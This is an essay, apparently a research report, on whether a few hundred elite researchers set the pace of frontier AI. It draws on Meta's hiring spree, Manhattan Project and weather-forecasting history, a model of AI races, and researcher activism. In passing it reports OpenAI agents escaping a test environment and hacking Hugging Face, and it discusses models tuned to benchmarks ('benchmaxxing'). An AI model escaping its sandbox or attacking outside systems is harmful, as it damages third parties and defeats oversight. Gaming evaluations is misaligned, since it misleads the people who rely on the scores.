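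Zuckerberg responded by hiring experienced people. In June 2025 Meta paid \$14.3 billion for a 49 percent stake in Scale AI, a company that labels training data, and as part of the deal hired its 28-year-old chief executive, Alexandr Wang, as Meta's chief AI officer. Wang took charge of a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. By August, according to Williams, Meta had hired more than 50 researchers. It reportedly offered one 24-year-old \$250 million, though packages in the tens of millions were more common. In October it laid off 600 people from its older AI units.

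Some recruits left almost at once. Wired reported in August 2025 that Avi Verma and Ethan Knight had gone back to OpenAI after less than a month, and that Rishabh Agarwal, who had come from Google DeepMind, was leaving too. LeCun, who had been at Meta since 2013, announced his departure in November. The new team still finished pretraining a model code-named Avocado by the end of December. Meta had planned to release it in March 2026 but postponed the release because the model did worse than rival models in internal tests of reasoning, coding and writing.

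The model came out on 8 April as Muse Spark. The Decoder reports that it scored 52 on Artificial Analysis' index, against 18 for Llama 4 Maverick, and ranked behind only models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. It was weaker at agentic tasks. Williams suspected that its benchmark scores overstated its usefulness. He thought Meta's obsession with metrics would help the company catch up but guide it poorly once it got near the frontier.

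### Meta's later models on one scale

Two common accounts of Meta's hiring spree seem to contradict each other. One is that it failed. Vanian and Boorstin, in *Meta's $14 billion AI bet on Alexandr Wang yields mixed results*, called the results underwhelming a year after Wang's arrival and put Meta far behind OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the market. The other is that it succeeded. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, released in September 2026, scored 62 on Artificial Analysis' index, while OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, scored 61.

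The 62 is real, but it is the score of a version that Meta had so far given only to partners. The version customers could use scored 61, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026). The 61 attributed to Astra looks like a mistake. In Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3 vs GPT-5.6 Sol*, the OpenAI model with 61 points is GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, and OpenAI didn't begin releasing Astra until a day after Muse Spark 1.3 came out. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs Muse Spark 1.3* compares the two on the same version of the index, with Astra scoring 53 and Muse Spark 48.

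The index changes often, and scores from different versions aren't comparable. The table gives the highest score for each model where one is available. The version 4.3 scores for Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, which Meta released on 12 October, come from Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models have touched the frontier*.

| Model | Version 4.1 | Version 4.3 | Version 5.0 |
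|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | – | – | 59 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | 58 | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 53 | 57 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 53 | 49 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | – | 53 | 50 |
| Muse Wonder Full | – | 56 | – |
| Muse Wonder | – | 52 | – |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 62 | 48 | 37 |

Version 4.3 is the fairest basis for judging Meta, because it covers both generations of Muse and their main rivals. On that version, Meta went from 5 points behind Astra to 3 points ahead of it in less than six weeks, and came within 2 points of the best model. After a year without releasing a language model, Meta was back at the frontier, or very close to it. The claim that the spree failed was premature, at least with regard to models. Vanian and Boorstin were writing before Meta's summer releases, and their point about the market may still hold, since a good model doesn't bring customers at once.

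Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 was 4 points behind Claude Fable 5.1 on version 4.1 and 5 behind on version 4.3, but it is 12 behind on version 5.0. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* also puts it 7 points below the median for models in its price range. According to the Artificial Analysis methodology, 30 percent of the new index comes from two tests that weren't in version 4.3, one of changes to open-source software and one of scientific work in a terminal. The new index also uses harder subsets of some old tests. The wider gap is what we would expect if Williams was right and Meta had tuned its models to the older tests, although a model can also simply be weak at the work that the new tests measure.

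Muse Wonder Full's score on the new scale is hard to predict. If it lost as many points as Muse Spark 1.3 did, it would score 45, well behind the leaders. If it gained as many as Astra did, it would score 60 and lead.

Other evidence puts Meta's summer models slightly below the top. *Meta Sparks A Price War* reports that Muse Spark 1.1 ranked sixth in blind comparisons by human users but only in the middle of the field at agentic coding. Scores also depend on the grading model. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the model that grades some of its tests, and Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points, while most models moved by less than one. Meta's price advantage also depended on the benchmark version. Muse Spark 1.3 was the cheapest model at its level on version 4.1, but on version 4.3 Astra at a medium setting scored 2 points higher and cost slightly less per task.

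Meta seems to know about the problem. Its *Muse Wonder* (2026) discusses complaints about "benchmaxxing", or tuning a model to popular tests, and compares performance on tasks the company targeted in post-training with performance on tasks it didn't. Muse Wonder Full did better on the untargeted tasks than the trend for Muse Spark 1.3 would predict, which Meta attributes to a larger and stronger base model. Meta chose both sets of tasks, so the result would be more convincing if outsiders replicated it, but it fits the scale view that a bigger model improves even on tasks it wasn't trained for.

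### What explains Meta's recovery

More compute probably explains the step from Muse Spark to Muse Wonder better than the step from Llama 4 to Muse Spark. Meta's capital spending rose from \$39 billion in 2024 to \$72 billion in 2025, and it trained Muse Wonder at Prometheus, a new data centre that draws about a gigawatt. But Meta already had plenty of chips when it made Llama 4. In April 2026 it said that a better pretraining recipe, developed over nine months, let it match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute.

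Muse Spark came out a year after Maverick with a tenfold gain, which matches Anson Ho's best guess for the whole field's yearly progress. If he is right, Meta's new team mostly caught up with what its competitors had learned in the meantime. Some other estimates put the field's yearly gain at threefold. At that rate, a tenfold gain equals about two years of ordinary progress, which would fit a company that had started well behind. Meta's figure is rough because the company measured the gain by extrapolating from small models.

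Distillation may have saved Meta some time. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that the team was using outputs from Google's Gemma, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Alibaba's Qwen to train Avocado. These open models were not as good as the leading closed models of the time. They could have provided cheap training examples, but copying these models can't explain how Meta came to rank above them.

The reorganisation is harder to assess because it happened at the same time as the hiring. Wang's group had its own chips and direct access to Zuckerberg, and it didn't have to negotiate with the people who had built Llama 4. Some of Meta's old researchers might have done much better under the same conditions. Zuckerberg never tested this, since he hired outsiders and laid off many of the people who could have been the comparison group.

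Hiring the recruits still made financial sense. Fifty people at \$50 million each would cost \$2.5 billion, about 3.5 percent of what Meta spent on data centres and equipment in 2025. They would pay for themselves if they made that infrastructure 3.5 percent more useful.

Meta's gain was also much larger than its rivals' loss. OpenAI's models kept improving at about the same rate after some of its researchers left for Meta. This makes sense if the recruits mainly brought recipes, which their old employers still had. Fifty people can therefore transform a company that lacks their knowledge without being essential to the companies they left. The transfer of recipes would also explain why Meta caught up so fast and, on version 4.3, stopped just short of the lead.

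Tulloch's departure doesn't test this yet. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reported on 9 September, citing one unnamed source, that he had put off leaving until Meta launched its Muse assistant. He had been there for about 11 months and was one of the best-paid employees in the industry. Meta released Muse Wonder five weeks later, but he was there for most of its development. The first Muse model that Meta starts without him will be a better test.

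## Small expert groups in earlier strategic technology programmes

Older government programmes offer clearer contrasts than Google and Meta do, because some had eminent specialists but little money, while others had plenty of money and a rival's secrets. The best known of these programmes, the Manhattan Project, built the first atomic bombs for the United States during the Second World War.

### A small laboratory in a very large project

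The Manhattan Project employed 125,310 people at its peak in June 1944. Turnover was high, at 20 percent a month among Hanford's construction crews. Wellerstein therefore estimates that about 485,000 people had worked on the project by August 1945 (*How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, 2013).

Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, had at most a couple of thousand workers in his figures, which cover contractors' employees. The Army also sent technically trained soldiers, and more than 1,800 of them were there by September 1945, according to the US Department of Energy. Los Alamos National Laboratory says about 29 percent of these soldiers held degrees, which makes roughly 500 graduates. With the civilian scientists, the laboratory may have had around a thousand scientists and engineers. This is a guess, but it would be less than 1 percent of the project's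 peak workforce.

The money was just as unevenly divided. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts spending at \$1.89 billion by the end of 1945. Oak Ridge, which enriched uranium, and Hanford, which made plutonium, took 84 percent of it. Los Alamos took 4 percent, and research and development elsewhere took another 4 percent. In *The price of the Manhattan Project*, Wellerstein (2013) writes that the bomb was arguably more a project of industrial production than of science. He quotes J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, who told Congress in 1945 that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb".

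Los Alamos was always short of staff. *Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961), an official account from 1946 and 1947, reports that the working population doubled about every nine months. Junior scientists and skilled technicians were the hardest to find, and a housing shortage made it harder still to attract and keep them. Senior scientists were fairly easy to recruit because the laboratory needed few of them, its staff usually knew them already, and many were anxious to join. Pay is not a guide to who was scarce, because wage rules nearly froze salaries above \$400 a month and technicians often earned more than the younger scientists who ranked above them.

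### The switch to implosion

An atomic bomb has to bring together enough uranium or plutonium for a runaway chain reaction. If a stray neutron starts the reaction before the material is fully assembled, the bomb blows itself apart with little force, which physicists call predetonation. In the gun design, an explosive charge fires one piece of the material into another. Suppose that stray neutrons appear at an average rate of $R$ per second, that any one of them would start the reaction, and that assembly takes $t$ seconds. The probability that none appears too early is

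$$P=e^{-Rt}.$$

If $Rt$ is 0.1, the bomb works about 90 percent of the time. With ten times as many neutrons, it works 37 percent of the time, and the gun would have to be ten times as fast to compensate. But according to *Technical Review to August 1944*, a chapter of the official history, a gun's weight rises with the square of its velocity. The faster gun would therefore weigh 100 times as much. The plutonium gun already needed a velocity of about 3,000 feet per second, close to the limit of ordinary gun design, and it had to fit in an aircraft.

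Two false leads helped physicists at Los Alamos find the extra neutrons in reactor-made plutonium. A French report that polonium emitted neutrons, which the laboratory doubted, prompted them to build more sensitive detectors. Research on a uranium hydride bomb, which turned out to be a dead end, led them to expect that some plutonium-239 in a reactor would absorb another neutron and become plutonium-240. The earliest samples came from a cyclotron and had received much less irradiation than plutonium made in a reactor. When the first reactor-made plutonium arrived from Oak Ridge, measurements in the summer of 1944 showed that plutonium-240 often splits spontaneously and releases far too many neutrons for a gun-type bomb. The project's leaders gave up the plutonium gun on 17 July because keeping it would have required another huge plant to separate the two forms of plutonium, and there was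 no time to build one.

That left implosion, in which explosives surrounding a ball of plutonium squeeze it until it is dense enough for a chain reaction. Several people had thought of something similar before Los Alamos opened. According to the Department of Energy, Seth Neddermeyer had been testing it there, but his work drew relatively little attention because the gun seemed so simple and practical. In late 1943 John von Neumann, a Princeton mathematician, visited and proposed using much more explosive to drive the material together much faster. The laboratory's theorists soon realised that this would compress solid metal, so a bomb would need less plutonium and the plutonium could be less pure. The idea was hard to grasp because metal barely compresses under ordinary pressures.

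By the time the gun design failed, Los Alamos had been working seriously on implosion for about nine months. Without von Neumann's visit, it might have had to start almost from nothing with only a year left in the project.

Turning the idea into a weapon took many more people. Explosive detonated at one point sends out a spreading wave, and where several such waves met around the core, jets of metal shot ahead of the rest. James Tuck, a British physicist, suggested explosive lenses, which combine fast and slow explosives so that the waves merge into one that closes in evenly. The laboratory solved the equations for the collapse on IBM calculating machines it had ordered for a different problem.

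Oppenheimer created two new divisions for implosion in August 1944. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, James Conant, one of the project's overseers, sent Los Alamos every scientist that Chicago and Oak Ridge could spare and hired all the machinists he could find. Hawkins and colleagues describe how a rocket team at the California Institute of Technology worked on components and ran a standby implosion programme after Los Alamos had settled on its own design. The implosion bomb worked in its first test on 16 July 1945, one day short of a year after the decision to abandon the gun design.

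The specialists and the factories each made the other valuable. Without implosion, the plutonium from Hanford, which had cost \$390 million, would have been useless in the war. But the United States would still have had a uranium gun bomb. In August 1944 the project's military head, General Leslie Groves, promised one by 1 August 1945, and one or two more by the end of the year. Solving implosion let the country make many more bombs, but it hardly changed when the first one was ready for use.

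### Soviet, British and German programmes

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the American test. It was a close copy of the American plutonium bomb, whose design Klaus Fuchs, a theorist in the British group at Los Alamos, had given to Soviet intelligence. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), thought the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without espionage, so the secrets probably saved two or three years.

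Soviet physicists still had to check the information, and they needed reactors, factories and uranium before they could use it. Wellerstein mentions estimates of about 600,000 workers, similar to the American total. Some tacit knowledge arrived with foreigners, the most useful of whom was probably Nikolaus Riehl, a German industrial scientist who knew how to produce pure uranium metal. By 1951 the Soviet physicists had tested a lighter and more powerful bomb of their own design. Their success shows that implosion could be solved again without the people who first solved it, though it doesn't show that ordinary scientists could have done it, because the Soviet physicists were excellent.

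Britain had more Los Alamos veterans than the Soviet Union but less money. William Penney, a consultant on the first American test, led Britain's postwar bomb project, and others from Los Alamos joined him. The British government decided to build a bomb in January 1947 and tested one in October 1952, almost six years later. The Soviet Union took four years from the start of its all-out effort in August 1945. Two countries are too few for a firm conclusion, but the Soviet Union's stolen documents and enormous resources seem to have helped at least as much as Britain's team with direct experience.

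Germany kept Werner Heisenberg, Otto Hahn and other eminent scientists, although it had driven many of their colleagues abroad. In early 1942 the German army concluded that an atomic bomb would come too late to affect the war. By a common estimate, Germany spent 8 million marks in total, or about \$2 million, a thousandth of what the United States spent. Wellerstein judges that the Germans were not very far behind in scientific understanding but never came close to industrial production.

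It is impossible to say whether the German physicists would have succeeded with American resources, since they also made mistakes. In 1941 Walther Bothe measured a sample of graphite and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons for use in a reactor. In the United States, Leo Szilard suspected that impurities caused such results and pressed manufacturers for purer graphite, which the first reactor then used. One expert's judgement saved the graphite approach there, but in Germany Wilhelm Hanle identified the impurities too, and the German army reportedly stayed with heavy water because purifying graphite would have cost too much.

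### Weather forecasts and scarce computers

Von Neumann also helped to start numerical weather prediction, in which a computer uses the equations of physics to calculate future weather from present conditions. *The First Compute Arms Race* (Yang, 2025) traces how five countries adopted it and draws lessons for AI in science. In 1950 von Neumann, Jule Charney and Ragnar Fjørtoft published the first computer forecasts, made on the US Army's ENIAC over 33 days and nights. Each 24-hour forecast took about 24 hours to produce, which was too slow for practical use, but the results were good enough to interest weather services around the world.

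| Country | First computer dedicated to forecasting | First operational forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 1954 | 1954 |
| United States | 1955 | 1955 |
| Japan | 1959 | 1959 |
| Canada | 1963 | 1963 |
| United Kingdom | 1959 | 1965 |

Four of the five countries began operational forecasting in the year they got a computer. Yang sees a strong correlation between the two, but some of it is inevitable, because a weather service can't issue daily computer forecasts without regular use of a computer and is unlikely to buy one before it has people who want to use it.

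Japan provides better evidence that computers were the bottleneck. Shigekata Syono's group at Tokyo University was publishing research on the method in 1950, and one of his students, Kanzaburo Gambo, later spent two years with Charney's team at Princeton. The group had so little money that many graduate students worked as tutors, and its researchers used a slow machine built from electromechanical relays. The national weather agency began operational forecasts in the same year that it finally bought an IBM computer. By the early 1960s almost a dozen of Syono's students had emigrated to the United States, where there were more jobs and more computers.

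Sweden's early start owed much to Carl-Gustaf Rossby, a leading meteorologist who had helped von Neumann set up the Princeton group. He moved back to Stockholm after the war and invited colleagues from abroad. Sweden's civilian weather institute turned down his proposal for daily forecasts, so he persuaded the air force to pay for them, and in September 1954 they proved very successful during an exercise with 45,000 troops. The civilian institute didn't start its own until 1961, so Rossby may have brought Sweden's forecasts forward by as much as seven years. But the United States began a year after Sweden, so his move affected Sweden's rank much more than the date of the world's first operational forecasts.

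Britain had plenty of expertise, but its first dedicated computer could do only about 300 calculations a second, compared with 12,000 for Japan's. The head of its research programme, Reginald Sutcliffe, also favoured a more realistic model that needed more computing power, and he wasn't enthusiastic about machines replacing forecasters. In 1965 a new director, John Mason, announced that operational forecasts would begin within a month. His staff said they needed another six to 12 months but met the deadline, so at least the last part of the delay was a management problem.

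Yang writes that a small group of talented researchers drove the rapid progress of the early years. The histories of the five countries fit that description, though the researchers also needed others to provide them with a computer.

### When small groups mattered, and how AI differs

Individuals mattered most when nobody yet knew which approach would work. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb might need only about a pound of uranium-235, when most physicists assumed it would take tons. Their figure was far too low, but it persuaded the British government to investigate, and the British findings later helped convince the Americans. Von Neumann's advice on implosion and Charney's first forecasts also came at this early stage. Once others knew that an approach worked, they could follow it without the pioneers. But the pioneers'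 ideas produced a bomb or a daily forecast only where a government paid for factories or computers.

If frontier AI progress now comes mainly from scaling up known methods, it is closer to the Manhattan Project in 1945 than to Frisch and Peierls's work in Birmingham in 1940, and many skilled people should be able to contribute. If the next advance depends on an unknown method, a few researchers could matter as much as Frisch and Peierls did. The historical cases don't show which description is right, and there are several reasons not to apply them too directly to AI.

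If one frontier AI developer failed, a competitor could take over, whereas the United States had only one main laboratory designing its atomic bombs, Los Alamos, and no competitor to replace it. The Manhattan Project instead guarded against failure by funding three methods of enriching uranium as well as the production of plutonium.

Commercial competition also changes where people work. When implosion became urgent in 1944, the government could move scientists from Chicago to New Mexico without offering them large sums. No one can reassign Anthropic's researchers to OpenAI when OpenAI has a harder problem, so AI developers have to outbid one another for staff, although the resulting moves also spread methods.

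The three fields differ in openness. Weather researchers published their methods, and Swedish engineers based their computer largely on von Neumann's. The bomb's designers worked in secret, and the Soviet Union needed spies to learn what they had done. Frontier AI developers publish some methods and keep others secret. Rivals should therefore take longer to reproduce an AI advance than weather services took to learn from Charney's paper, but they need much less espionage than the Soviet Union did.

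The Manhattan Project had a fixed goal, and Los Alamos had to solve implosion only once, whereas AI developers need new improvements every few months. A few hundred people could set the pace of AI progress for years only if they kept finding ideas that nobody else was about to find.

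## What follows for the AI race if the claim is true or false

If a few hundred researchers set the pace of frontier AI, a strike by them would slow the whole field. If they only decide which company leads, a strike at one company would mostly help its rivals. If they do neither, their employers would replace them and carry on.

### What a hire, a departure or a refusal to work would change

Suppose that 150 key people set the pace of progress, and that the pace is proportional to how many of them are working with frontier compute. If 50 of them refused to work for six months, the field would lose two months of progress. One retirement would slow the field by 0.7 percent.

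A move between rivals sets the field back much less, because the researcher keeps working, and it can speed the field up if the researcher gets more compute or brings useful methods. But constant recruiting could slow the field, because frequent departures can interrupt projects, as Axios notes. If 30 of the 150 researchers changed employer in a year and each lost three months of useful work, the field would lose 5 percent of that year's progress. Hiring someone from outside the frontier developers adds to the group once the newcomer has learned the work.

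If key researchers affect only how companies rank, a hire, a departure or a refusal to work at one company changes the companies' order but not the field's pace. If these researchers refused to work at all the leading companies, the field would slow, but only until another company caught up. If the best company unaffected by the refusal were four months behind, the field would take four months to get back to where it was, and would then remain four months behind where it would otherwise have been. The delay could be longer, since followers catch up partly by copying and would have nobody ahead of them to copy.

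If the few hundred researchers determine neither the field's pace nor their companies' rank, a company that loses some of them can hire replacements from a large pool, and its rank depends on its chips. Recruiting from a rival then has no lasting effect, and a company that pays \$100 million for a researcher wastes most of the money. A strike delays a company until it has trained replacements. In the meantime, the company could rent its idle chips to a competitor, as SpaceX does with xAI's, and the field would hardly slow.

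### A model of the race

A change in how AI companies rank could matter even if the pace of progress stays the same, because a company with a rival close behind has more reason to skimp on safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this idea.

Several teams race to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability $c$, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum $\mu$. It chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is $c-s$, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

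Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at $1-e$. The number $e$ measures enmity. When $e$ is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when $e$ is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams with capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 that know each other's strength, and let enmity be 0.5. The weaker team can win only by choosing a safety level more than 0.3 below the leader's. If the leader chooses $s$, the weaker team can expect at most $s-0.3$ from undercutting it and $0.5s$ from letting it win. Undercutting pays only if $s$ is above 0.6. The leader therefore chooses 0.6 and wins, with a 40 percent risk of disaster. With enmity at 1, the weaker team gains nothing from the leader's success, so the leader can afford a safety level of only 0.3, and the risk is 70 percent. In general, if $\Delta$ is the gap in capability between the top two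 teams, the leader chooses

$$s=\frac{\Delta}{e},$$

up to a maximum of 1.

The table gives the average risk over all possible capabilities for two teams with enmity at 1, calculated from the formulas Armstrong and colleagues derive.

| Maximum capability ($\mu$) | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
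| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

The risk falls as $\mu$ rises because skipping precautions then helps a team less. Dropping every precaution adds at most 1 to a team's score. That is enough to take the weakest possible team past the strongest if $\mu$ is 0.5, but it covers only a quarter of the gap between them if $\mu$ is 4.

More surprisingly, teams take more risks when they know each other's strength. A leader who can see that a rival is close behind cuts its precautions. When teams know only their own strength, the weak ones cut precautions the most, but they seldom win. Adding teams usually raises the risk too. With full information and a $\mu$ of 2, going from two teams to five raises it from 42 to 67 percent.

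These percentages aren't forecasts, because the model assumes a single race with one winner, in which precautions never help a team go faster. Real developers can lose time through carelessness. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

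### Scarce researchers in the model

The model doesn't cover hiring, so applying it to scarce researchers is an inference. Scarcity could make the race safer. If few people can do the work and one company employs most of them, that company has a wide lead and can take precautions without falling behind. If their skill also matters much more than haste, $\mu$ is high, which lowers the risk further.

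Researchers who change employers could have the opposite effect. In the earlier example, the teams are at 0.9 and 0.6, enmity is 1 and the risk is 70 percent. Suppose that one researcher at each team is worth 0.1. If the leader's researcher joins the weaker team, the gap shrinks to 0.1 and the risk rises to 90 percent. If that researcher brings a recipe that the leader can also keep using, the gap is 0.2 and the risk is 80 percent. If the weaker team's researcher joins the leader instead, the gap grows to 0.5 and the risk falls to 50 percent. So a hire that only changes the companies' relative positions could still change how careful the leader is. The median lead on Epoch AI's index has lasted about seven weeks, which suggests that the real gaps are small.

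But people who have worked at two companies may build some trust between them. If the move that carried the recipe also halved enmity, the risk would be 60 percent, lower than before anybody moved. Moves don't always build trust, since Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI and the two companies compete fiercely. New hires also know how strong their old employer is. In the model, knowing a rival's strength usually raises the risk, but it can reduce the risk when capability counts for little and enmity is low.

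### Whether a small group could slow the race

OpenAI's staff have shown that they can overrule its board. After the directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, 747 of the 770 employees signed a letter within days, threatening to quit and join Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The Associated Press could not confirm that every signature came from an employee (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023). Fortune (2023) reported that Ilya Sutskever signed too, although he had been on the board and many believed he had led the move against Altman. OpenAI announced Altman's return within two days of the letter.

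The OpenAI staff's threat to leave for Microsoft is weak evidence that a small group could slow AI down. It came from 97 percent of the staff, not from a few top researchers. They would have continued the same work at Microsoft, so the threat was to OpenAI's position in the race rather than to the field's pace. They weren't demanding more caution either. Anonymous sources told Bloomberg that Altman and Sutskever had disagreed about how fast to commercialise AI. If Sutskever was the more cautious of the two, as people generally assumed, the staff's victory probably favoured speed.

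The letter "Pacing the Frontier", which was about the speed of AI development, had 1,134 signatories when it appeared on 28 July 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list that day and counted 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta and Thinking Machines signed, as did at least five OpenAI employees who gave pretraining as their job. But recruiters, sales staff and a content producer also signed, so the total isn't a count of people who could stop a training run. Another 267 signed anonymously.

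According to the text in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Decoder points out that the letter doesn't call for a pause. Amodei signed it and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, so it wasn't a revolt against management. The signatories wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They didn't offer to slow the whole field by refusing to work, perhaps because they doubted that it would succeed, or perhaps because they didn't want to strike.

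So far, researchers have had a more visible effect on their employers' politics than on the pace of their employers' progress. In October, Curi (2026) reported in the Axios article *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that a small group of elite researchers had extraordinary influence inside OpenAI and other leading companies because they were so hard to replace. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another \$25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. Employees also claimed some credit for OpenAI's decision to support a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California.

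OpenAI told Curi that its policy followed from what it saw in its own technology, but executives also faced a growing political backlash. OpenAI's tolerance has limits, too. The day before the article appeared, the company fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* disputes the allegation.

When one group refuses to do something, another can often do it instead. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company would not let its models be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging their companies to resist the same pressure. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that both companies were nevertheless said to be negotiating to accept the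 arrangement Anthropic had rejected.

Astral Codex Ten suggests that employees of rival companies make pacts to get around this. If OpenAI told its researchers to build a looped transformer, a design whose reasoning is harder to monitor, they could ask their counterparts at Anthropic to promise to strike if Anthropic built one. Neither company would then have to fear that the other would build one. The essay argues that such deals would attract less antitrust scrutiny than an agreement between the companies, but admits that this example may be borderline legal. American law protects workers who act together over working conditions, but companies may fire those who strike over wider safety concerns.

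The strikers' real protection would be that their employer couldn't replace them, which the large-pool view denies. Astral Codex Ten also concedes that Meta or DeepSeek could still build the system.

A strike in only one company could make matters worse. In the race model, with enmity at 1, a strike that sets the leader back by 0.2 reduces its lead from 0.3 to 0.1 and raises the risk from 70 to 90 percent. The same strike at the weaker team lowers the risk from 70 to 50 percent. If both teams are set back by 0.2, the lead and the risk stay the same, and the strikers gain only time, which the model doesn't include.

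A delay can be useful even if companies eventually replace everyone who leaves. If half of the key people leave, and their replacements improve steadily and become equally good after a year, the field loses three months. If a fifth leave, it loses about five weeks. Developers could use three months to improve security and test models, if they still employ people who want to do so. If only the most cautious researchers leave, they may gain a short delay but lose their influence over what happens afterwards.

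Outsiders can also learn from a refusal. When Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026 and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", losing one researcher can hardly have slowed the company. But The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) describes employees of four companies discussing his posts, and some of them urging executives to pause. In the same week, Altman told staff that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, and Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace. The Hugging Face break-in had already alarmed many of these people, so Coxon was only partly responsible for their reactions.

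In a statement published in early September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws wrote that coordinated efforts to "pace the frontier" were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026).

Researchers would have to agree on what they want before they could use much of this leverage. *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (Wright, November 2026) summarises an Axios report based on more than two dozen anonymous sources. In the report, some researchers wanted to halt all training of new models, while others thought that people would always be able to control them. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, both companies replied that safety concerns could slow their releases, but neither promised to stop training.

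### What governments would restrict

A government that wants to slow a rival gets the quickest result by restricting whatever the rival is short of. For example, a country might have enough researchers for 100 units of progress a year and enough chips for 120, with neither able to replace the other. Losing a tenth of its researchers would cut progress to 90, but it would have to lose more than a sixth of its chips before progress slowed at all. If people are the constraint, governments should use visas to compete for researchers, limit their own experts' travel and protect know-how. If compute is the constraint, they should concentrate on chips and data centres.

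The United States has mainly targeted China's compute by restricting sales of advanced chips. DeepSeek's shortage of chips suggests this was sensible. China's response is harder to interpret. Donald Trump said that Beijing had broadly refused to let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's H200 chips because "they want to develop their own", according to Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*. If he is right, China is giving up compute now to become less dependent later. It could still consider compute important, since it has good reason to fear that Washington will cut off the supply again. The research company IDC estimates that Chinese manufacturers already have 41 percent of the domestic market for AI chips, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*.

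Beijing restricts people too. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report from May 2026, says important AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek must get approval before travelling abroad. Officials reportedly choose them by their importance to the country rather than just by seniority or employer, which would make sense if a small group of researchers determines the pace of progress. In September 2026, The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now needed approval as well, even for short trips. Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and the responsible ministry didn't respond to Bloomberg's questions.

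A separate, public Chinese regulation took effect on 15 September. Shanghai Municipal Government's *China issues new regulation on exit-entry administration* (2026) summarises its 19 articles. The government can now stop citizens from leaving if they have broken export control or technology trade rules in ways that may threaten industrial or technological security. *China's new exit and entry regulation* (Zhou, 2026) notes that these bans have no fixed time limit, whereas bans for other offences last six months to three years. The authorities don't have to notify the person if doing so might affect national security.

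These measures show that Beijing values its researchers, but not that it considers them irreplaceable, because even a researcher whom a company could replace in a month can take a recipe abroad. Bloomberg's sources said that officials had become more afraid of losing technology and talent after Meta agreed to pay \$2 billion for Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore. China ordered Meta to undo the purchase and reportedly barred two of Manus' founders from leaving the country.

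Travel limits may also shrink the pool of researchers they are meant to protect. The Straits Times warns that ambitious engineers may go abroad earlier in their careers, before the government considers them important. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that China had done well at attracting talent home, but that these trips home might now be "one way journeys". Researchers abroad have less reason to return if they expect to lose their freedom to travel.

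American visa policy creates a similar conflict. If people are the constraint, every Chinese graduate the United States turns away is a loss to its own developers and a possible gain for China's. Officials may still accept that loss to protect secrets. More Chinese researchers now stay at home, which the Carnegie Endowment attributes partly to a 2020 restriction on certain Chinese students and researchers. That restriction was already in force when Carnegie collected its earlier figures in 2022, so it can explain the later rise only if it took several years to have an effect. That is plausible, because a student who would have started an American doctorate in 2020 might not have been looking for a job until 2025. The United States still gained 2,145 more researchers than it lost in Carnegie's 2025 sample, so its visa rules haven't ended its advantage.

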